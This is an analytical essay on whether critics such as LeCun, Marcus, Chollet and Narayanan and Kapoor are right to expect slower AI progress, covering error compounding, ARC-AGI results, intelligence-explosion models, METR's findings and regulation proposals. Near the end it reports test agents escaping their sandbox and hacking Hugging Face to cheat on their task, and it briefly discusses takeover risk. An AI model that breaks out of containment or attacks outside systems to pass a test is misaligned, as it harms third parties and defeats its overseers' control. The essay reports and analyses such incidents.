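If 20 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key, and the error rate is 1% at those tokens and 0.001% elsewhere, the answer is right about 81% of the time. Spreading the same average error rate evenly over all 1,000 tokens would give practically the same result, so concentrating the errors does not by itself help. The gain depends on a further claim, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer does, so that the average error rate falls as answers get longer. That is plausible for an essay that settles its main points early, but less obvious for a long calculation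 in which every line matters.

Models can also recover from mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) finds in a formal analysis that a single wrong token makes an answer fail only when the output has to match the target exactly. Otherwise, an answer fails once its accumulated errors exceed what the task tolerates. For most language tasks, this means the model has committed to a meaning it can't recover from.

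If a model repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate per token drops from 1% to 0.1%. The success rate for a 100-token answer then rises from 37% to 90%, but at 1,000 tokens it falls back to 37%. Self-correction makes the feasible answer ten times longer but does not remove the limit on its length.

Models also miss errors in their own output that they reliably fix when told the errors came from somebody else, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Inserting the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89%. Running a program or checking a proof by computer can reveal errors without relying on the model to detect them, which is probably one reason AI has advanced furthest in the two fields LeCun exempts.

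LeCun's argument still shows that a model with any fixed error rate above zero will probably fail a long enough task. But the error rate isn't fixed. Under his formula, a model with error rate e succeeds half the time on tasks of length about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Dan Williams reports that task lengths have doubled steadily, which is roughly what one would expect if developers kept halving the error rate. To establish a hard ceiling, LeCun would have to show that the error rate can't fall below some level, and his calculation doesn't show that.

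### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks become unreliable on cases unlike those they trained on. In one simple early example, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong. A person would have picked up the rule "copy whatever is there", which works for any digit. Marcus concluded that AI needs symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules like those in an ordinary computer program. He wants "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine symbols with neural networks.

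Marcus's complaint is about the cases where a model that seemed brilliant suddenly fails. The usual reply is that large models train on so much data that few cases remain unfamiliar, and that they can write and run programs whenever they need exact rules. This is a good reply about average performance, but it doesn't address the sudden failures.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how often that still happens. They wrote questions that look trivial, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of the models they tested got it wrong and at least three out of four people solved it without tools. They then wrote variants of each question that changed details, such as names or layout, but required the same skill. The final exam has 544 questions in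 families of four.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They then applied a stricter standard, under which a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this standard, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%.

The result also tests the assumption in LeCun's formula that errors are independent. If they were, a model that is right 97% of the time would have a 61% chance (0.97^16) of getting sixteen answers in a row right. The actual average was 86%, so the mistakes cluster on particular questions, and the models get most of the others right every time.

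Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. More reasoning time helped the models much less on questions with pictures than on text-only ones. This is the best evidence in the exam for LeCun's view that today's models are weakest at interpreting what they see.

The exam is only moderate evidence for Marcus. The failures are real, and an error rate of a few percent on trivial questions matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. But people working alone got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, a lower score than the leading models got. People would probably also have slipped if asked to answer sixteen times in a row, which nobody tested. The questions are also ones that earlier models had trouble with, so models fail at simple things less often in general than they do on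 this exam.

Marcus's proposal that AI needs symbols has held up rather well. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games it had never seen. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models.

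Other researchers have found that symbols help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had existing models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13% to 95%, with no change to the model. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network. It solved 13% of a set of grid puzzles at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest with a score of 24%, it reached 32%.

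Marcus seems to have been right that symbols are useful. It is less clear whether he was right that today's methods lack them, because Astra came from OpenAI, one of the companies he criticises. If Astra learned to build symbolic models through ordinary training, then AI needed symbols but didn't need a new design to get them. If OpenAI built in a symbolic component, Marcus was right on both counts. He complains, reasonably, that outsiders don't know enough about how the system works to tell. He thinks the key question now is how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks.

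### Chollet on learning efficiently

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice or data. In 2019 he proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, someone who plays decent chess after an afternoon of learning has shown more intelligence than a program that plays better after millions of games.

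His tests, the ARC-AGI series, are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Each puzzle in the 2019 version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. People need about 30 seconds to solve a 2019 puzzle and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, whose puzzles combine several rules.

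ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The score depends on how many actions this takes. *Schema* (2026), the paper behind the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, gives the formula. If people needed h actions the first time they played a level and the AI needed a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap of 1.15. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. An AI that completes only the first three levels of a six-level game can't score more than (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%, however few actions it uses.

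| Test | Earlier scores | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, best contest entry | 20% (2020), 53.5% (2024) | close to the maximum for leading models |
| ARC-AGI-2, best contest entry | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (March 2026), 7.8% (July), 62.7% (September) | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 (December) |
| ARC-AGI-3, company's own setup | 99.9% (September) | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra (December) |

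The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), the ARC-AGI-2 result won Yi-Chia Chen the contest's first grand prize.

ARC-AGI-3 has two rows because of an argument over what counts as a fair test. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI complained in July that this discarded its model's reasoning between moves, and described how two settings fixed the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that nobody may use a setup made specially for the benchmark, but that general settings open to every customer are fair. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores in September. In *Astra's AGI score came from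 a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributed the higher score to the setup. That seems harsh, because the setup let Astra reuse its own earlier reasoning, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

On the number of actions, Astra did better than people. It needed fewer than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

This damages Chollet's argument only in part. He was right about the method that dominated from 2019 to 2024, training ever larger models on ever more text. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that such models still do poorly on the 2019 puzzles unless developers also let them reason at length before they answer. But developers found that technique within a few years and built it on top of LLMs.

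High scores on the older tests may also be partly due to practice. When ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt included neither the colour code nor the name of the test. The foundation considered this strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. Companies can generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, and the test then measures skill again instead of learning. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

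ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of the efficiency that Chollet defined. It doesn't count reasoning between moves, so a model can do an enormous amount of computation before each action. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000, and the score ignores all of the model's training. Someone could fairly say that Astra explores efficiently without conceding that it learns efficiently.

The opposite objection is that the tests are too narrow. Aguilera Briones points out that they may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than intelligence in general. If so, both the low scores in March and the high scores now are weaker evidence about whether AGI has arrived than they seem. After the Astra release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that he hadn't specified a definition or test.

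ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas. The foundation sees this year's AI proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has formalised it, which it considers a different ability from having new ideas. Replacing each test that AI beats with a harder one is legitimate as long as ordinary people pass the new test easily. That may be difficult this time, because most people rarely have genuinely new ideas. An AI that failed such a test might still match most people, though it would fall short of superintelligence.

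### A limit on one method, and so a delay

If all these arguments are sound, making LLMs bigger will not be enough to reach superintelligence, and researchers will have to find another method or a major addition to this one. That would delay superintelligence but not rule it out, and none of the three critics claims otherwise. LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. Marcus has spent years recommending the design he thinks would work. Chollet implied that AGI is reachable when he complained that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

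The length of the delay depends on how different the missing method is. Letting models reason before they answer was enough to solve the puzzles that larger and larger LLMs had failed. Learning a world model from video may take much longer, since LeCun had already been working on video prediction for at least ten years when LLMs took off.

The answer also depends on what counts as today's methods. LeCun says that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that standard, he could be right about LLMs even if OpenAI or Anthropic reached superintelligence on schedule with a system built around an LLM. His claim would count against the companies' forecasts only if he named the additions to LLMs that they won't manage in time.

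## Why do others expect slow progress and slow effects even from very capable AI?

Someone can think that today's methods lack nothing important and still expect the world to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They expect its effects to take decades because inventing a technology is only the first step towards using it well.

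In the best-known reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue against six claims in the essay. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. The two sides disagree about how fast people adopt AI and about whether AI research can speed itself up so much that adoption hardly matters.

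### Four stages, each with its own delay

Narayanan set out the stages again last July in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The table combines these stages with the delays he and Kapoor describe.

| Stage | In software engineering | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | Researchers crowd around the same ideas, and some knowledge comes only from slow experiments |
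| Products | Companies build coding agents | A model that usually works is not yet a product people can rely on |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to use the agents well | Skills and habits take time to change, and mistakes are costly in sensitive work |
| Adaptation | Firms, jobs and laws change to suit the new tools | Many people and institutions have to change together |

Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He compares it to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to develop the better idea of sending power wherever it was needed and arranging the factory around an assembly line. Factories also had to train and hire workers differently.

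The need for safety also slows the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each version had to be safe enough to drive before it could collect the data for the next.

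A model can also become more capable without becoming much more dependable. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

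Even a perfectly reliable agent speeds up only the work it does. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when a share p of the work becomes s times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

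If AI does a third of a job 100 times faster (p = 1/3, s = 100), the whole job becomes only about 1.5 times faster. If it could do 99% of the job at that speed, the whole job would become about 50 times faster. So the argument depends heavily on how much of the work AI can't do, and that share is falling.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models matched human experts on it while AI's economic effects remained muted. The economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's boost to economic growth to about half a percentage point, from 2% a year to 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After thirty years, the economy would be about 16% larger than without that boost, which is a valuable gain but hardly a transformative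 one.

On the other side, spending on AI is accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. Revenue shows that people find AI useful, but a firm can buy a lot of AI before reorganising anything. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, still consider the effect on labour productivity uncertain.

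### Alexander's six objections

Alexander and his colleagues think the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones instead. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

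Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". Companies can give millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but its effects depend on how much people use it and for what. In an American Medical Association survey, many doctors used AI for jobs such as transcribing notes, but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

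These figures are old now, and another of Alexander's points probably matters more. In his scenario, the important early adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies use their own models to build better ones, how doctors use AI makes little difference at first. AI companies are also skilled users with few regulations to slow them down, so Narayanan and Kapoor's examples from hospitals and courts are weak evidence of how quickly they would adopt it.

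The second objection is that AI can learn from the world only so fast. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. Alexander and his colleagues reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so two decades of work on self-driving cars shows only that those systems needed too much data. They see no reason why future AI couldn't learn from less. A reader of their post objected that evolution may have given teenagers circuits for balance and movement, skills that AI would have to learn from scratch.

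Alexander is right that nobody has shown a fixed limit on learning from data, but some delays have other causes. Narayanan gives the example of testing medical treatments, which often takes 10 to 15 years. A better learner might need fewer patients, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years. To avoid that wait, AI would need a reliable substitute for the trial, such as a very good simulation of the body.

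Third, the two sides disagree about the word "superintelligence". Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale, and they would rather talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today would seem superintelligent to someone from the distant past because we have more knowledge and better tools, even though our biology is the same. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI.

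They also think people are already close to the best possible performance on many tasks. Nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent they are, because small errors in measurement grow too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the guide, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Narayanan mostly belongs with those who expect mild effects, but here he comes close to those who call superintelligence impossible.

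Alexander and his colleagues reply that size is hard to define too. Whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible one. They accept that forecasting has a ceiling but ask why it should be at the human level, when the best forecasters of each generation have done better than those of the last. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point. They never thought biology fixed human ability, and they say better tools will raise it further.

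That answer supports the prediction only if people working with an AI do better than the AI alone. In chess, a grandmaster who overrules a modern engine usually makes the move worse. If forecasting goes the same way, a person and an AI together will do only as well as the AI alone. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, reported in 2026 that the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead of the best AI and that people should expect parity in about six months. Parity would not refute the prediction, but would make it harder to defend.

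The other three objections are about policy. Alexander and his colleagues think monitoring and auditing can control AI of roughly human ability but not AI far beyond it. They argue that AI takeover shouldn't be set aside as a "speculative" risk, since forecasters also disagree widely about ordinary risks such as nuclear war. They also think a danger fifty years away can justify some preparation now. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help society recover from many kinds of surprises.

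Some members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology groups later wrote a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025). According to its summary, they agree that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until strong AGI arrives. They also expect that, until at least 2029, it will remain unsuitable for settings that need very high assurance. Their main disagreement is therefore about what happens if AI advances well beyond this stage.

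### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

Forecasters argued about growth curves long before language models. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini report that he later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Theodore Modis expects technology as a whole to follow an S-curve and level off. Ray Kurzweil accepts that each single technology levels off, but he thinks another with a steeper curve takes over each time, so technology as a whole never does.

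The usual S-curve is the logistic:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half of it, and k sets the speed. Long before t₀, the exponential term is so much larger than 1 that the 1 hardly matters, which leaves:

f(t) ≈ L × e^(−k·t₀) × e^(k·t)

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is close to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)), where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. The early data depend on L and t₀ only through the product L × e^(−k·t₀), so a curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a suitably later midpoint fits them equally well. If f is the logistic's current value, it falls below the exponential by a fraction f/L. At 2% of the ceiling, that gap is only 2%, which ordinary noise in the data easily hides.

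An S-curve forecast can be wrong even when growth seems to be levelling off. In the 2000s, Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and concluded that use would stop growing at about 72% of the population. It is now above 90%. Smartphones probably brought in many people who had never wanted a computer, the sort of second curve Kurzweil's theory allows for. But the theory makes it too easy to explain such growth afterwards, because it doesn't predict what will start the next curve or guarantee that the curve will start in time.

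The growth rate of a logistic curve, as a share of its current level f, is k(1 − f/L), which falls throughout as f rises toward its ceiling L. If a quantity's doubling time gets shorter, it isn't following a single logistic.

The most discussed curve of this kind in AI is METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete half the time. METR's original 2025 paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* put the newer trend at ten times a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the fast trend that Dan Williams described was still going in late 2026.

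That counts against a single S-curve for this measure, and it fits Kurzweil's picture fairly well, with training by trial and error as the newer, steeper curve. There could still be a ceiling, but with growth of ten times a year, a ceiling ten times higher would delay the levelling-off by only a year. People who disagree about the ceiling by a factor of a thousand could therefore expect the slowdown within three years of each other, but disagree completely about what AI will be able to do by then.

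### When would AI research speed itself up?

I. J. Good argued that better AI would do better AI research, leading to an intelligence explosion. But better research ability isn't enough by itself to speed up progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the remaining problems get harder faster than AI improves, AI could become a better researcher and still make slower progress.

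The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how quickly problems get harder in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher has halved about every 13 years.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses such evidence to argue against a rapid explosion. He adds that one slow step can hold back a whole process and that chips and energy have physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example at chess. He thinks people who predict an explosion are making an extraordinary claim and need much better evidence than they have given.

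Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the opposing case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. A simple version of the model has two quantities. A is the quality of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given chip, and R is the amount of research effort:

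growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

The constant c just sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times software doubles each time effort doubles.

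Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β = 0.5, then r = 2, and the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months. If β = 2, then r = 0.5, and the next two take 24 and 48 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the researchers improve only in the second.

Bloom's figures for chips are therefore less discouraging than they seem. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was about 5. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that r is only about a third. Thorstad is right that problems get harder, but he would need to show that AI software is more like the whole economy than like chips. Eth and Davidson thought the data on software made an r above 1 quite plausible, though the data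 are thin and r could fall as software approaches its limits.

Their model also assumes that AI researchers can make progress without more chips. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, doubt this because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and large experiments need a lot of computing power. With only enough chips for a thousand researchers, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

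Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula such as:

progress = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is computing power for experiments and R is research effort, both set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. With ρ = −0.4 and C fixed at 1, even unlimited research effort makes progress only 5.7 times faster. With ρ = −1, it can at most double the speed. If ρ is zero or higher, the speedup has no such cap.

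Davidson has replied that good researchers learn more from each experiment, can often use smaller ones, and find ways to run them more efficiently. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how far the two inputs could replace each other at leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two reasonable ways of setting up the calculation. In a later study, Davidson estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion of this kind would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

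### What researchers have measured so far

Until recently, people argued about this mainly with models and analogies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes tracking how much of AI research has been automated, and with what effect, instead of inferring it from benchmarks.

The best evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers. The near-doubling that Dan Williams cited compares the recent rate of improvement with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and it covers only well-specified tasks. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval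 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the speed doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold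 for automated research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and had good reason to object if Anthropic had distorted them. So the finding deserves a good deal of weight, but less than if other researchers could repeat the analysis.

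Earlier measurements show why benchmarks and experiments are better evidence than programmers' reports. METR (2026) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used early-2025 AI. In a later study, some of the same developers took about 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took only 4% less. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks for which AI helps most.

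Counting code can overstate research progress. In a post about Anthropic's figures, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that researchers can write much more code while their research speeds up far less, because when code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for less promising ideas. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested leading AI agents by giving them the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in August that the agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them based on poor data. When criticised, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

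Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, and that the reviewers knew AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Better software around the same models might also fix some of these failures, such as stopping too early. But the result is compatible with METR's. AI can speed up the parts of research that a computer can score, such as making a model run faster, while people still choose which questions are worth pursuing. By Amdahl's law, those choices would limit the overall gain.

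Both sides might therefore have expected a doubling in speed at this point. If people's judgement is the bottleneck, the multiplier should settle at a modest level, but if Eth and Davidson's r is above 1, the multiplier should keep rising as AI takes over more of the work, even without faster growth in computing power. A repeat of METR's study in a year would be much more informative than the first, especially if it included tasks with no clear right answer.

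### AGI soon, a changed world later

In 2015 Alexander thought the two sides differed mainly about when to start preparing. Timing still explains most of the dispute over risk, but people now disagree about both when AGI will arrive and when AI will transform the world.

The critics' timelines have shortened. *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, says of Narayanan and Kapoor that "Slow timelines ain't what they used to be". In his July keynote, Narayanan agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy once people remove the other obstacles. He also thinks a company could achieve some form of self-improvement in the laboratory. But he expects the transformation to take a couple of decades, and he denies that self-improvement would automatically produce superintelligence. Alexander and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that a self-improvement loop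 would begin within two to ten years and that its results would overwhelm the obstacles.

Suppose someone expects AGI in 2028 and a transformed economy in 2050. If the danger comes from people gradually handing companies and governments over to AI, society has more than twenty years to notice and refuse. Narayanan has this danger in mind when he argues that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be a catastrophe even if the AI behaved well. But if the danger comes from a system that escapes its developers' control, it could arrive in 2028, before most firms have changed how they work. Slow adoption would not help, because the system would not need anyone to adopt it.

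So Narayanan and Kapoor's long timeline is reassuring only if AI has to pass through institutions before it can do great harm. They think it does, because people can limit what AI controls. They concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. They also don't claim to know what comes after the decades their essay describes, so Alexander could be right about the dangers but expect them too soon.

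## What safeguards do critics want, and does a later date make them less urgent?

A critic's timeline doesn't reliably predict which safeguards they want. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the world, but they want governments to start preparing now. Gary Marcus predicts that nobody will reach AGI in 2027, and he still wants a regulator that can keep a new model off the market. Yann LeCun, who has accepted the need for precautions since 2015, thinks good engineering is enough.

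### Careful engineering and recovery from accidents

Among these critics, LeCun asks for the least. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He blamed the sandboxes and said that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. 박 reports that LeCun also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. If he is right, companies can fix such problems as they arise, without slowing down.

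Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, gives a similar account of the Hugging Face attack in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and told the program to look for complex ways of breaking into systems. The program attacked Hugging Face to cheat on its test, then finished the task and reported its results. Kaplan takes this as evidence that AI has no goals of its own. That seems right about this case, but OpenAI hadn't asked the program to attack another company. Many critics who want safeguards worry that a system will do just that, pursuing the goal it was given by means its makers never intended.

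LeCun claims that, given proper standards, AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft. The comparison supports more regulation than he seems to want. Airliners are safe partly because a government agency, not the manufacturer, decides whether a new design is safe enough to carry passengers, and because independent investigators examine crashes. Marcus uses the same comparison to argue for global rules.

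Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb shocks it didn't foresee. Their 2025 essay recommends measures such as reporting requirements for AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose "nonproliferation", their word for limiting who may build or hold powerful models. They think governments couldn't enforce these limits as training gets cheaper, and that relying on a few companies would create single points of failure.

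Computer security is the best case for resilience. In April Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at cyberattacks. Kaplan argues that the system that found the security holes could probably fix them in not much more time. Resilience is less convincing for a new virus, because even a quickly designed vaccine would still have to reach billions of people. Resilience would also help little against an AI system that took control from the people who were supposed to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that outcome unlikely enough to plan mainly for other outcomes.

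### A regulator that can refuse

Marcus asked the US Senate for an AI agency in 2023. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, he told a conference in Dubai this December that he wants a framework modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that it should be international so that companies can't move to countries with laxer rules. He also said that Sam Altman shouldn't be the one to decide whether OpenAI's new model is safe. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that in October Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, called for an FDA-style approval process.

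The drug model is attractive mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the company. A drug maker has to show that a product is safe and effective before selling it, while most software companies can sell first and deal with complaints later. Marcus also wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but he argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that liability can't replace regulation. One reason is that no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would do too little to prevent one.

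An AI regulator would have to act before a product went on sale, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The FDA also reviews plans for human trials before they begin, which is probably the closer model. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that covers development as well as sale. Under that wording, companies could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. Before building systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had sufficient control and oversight.

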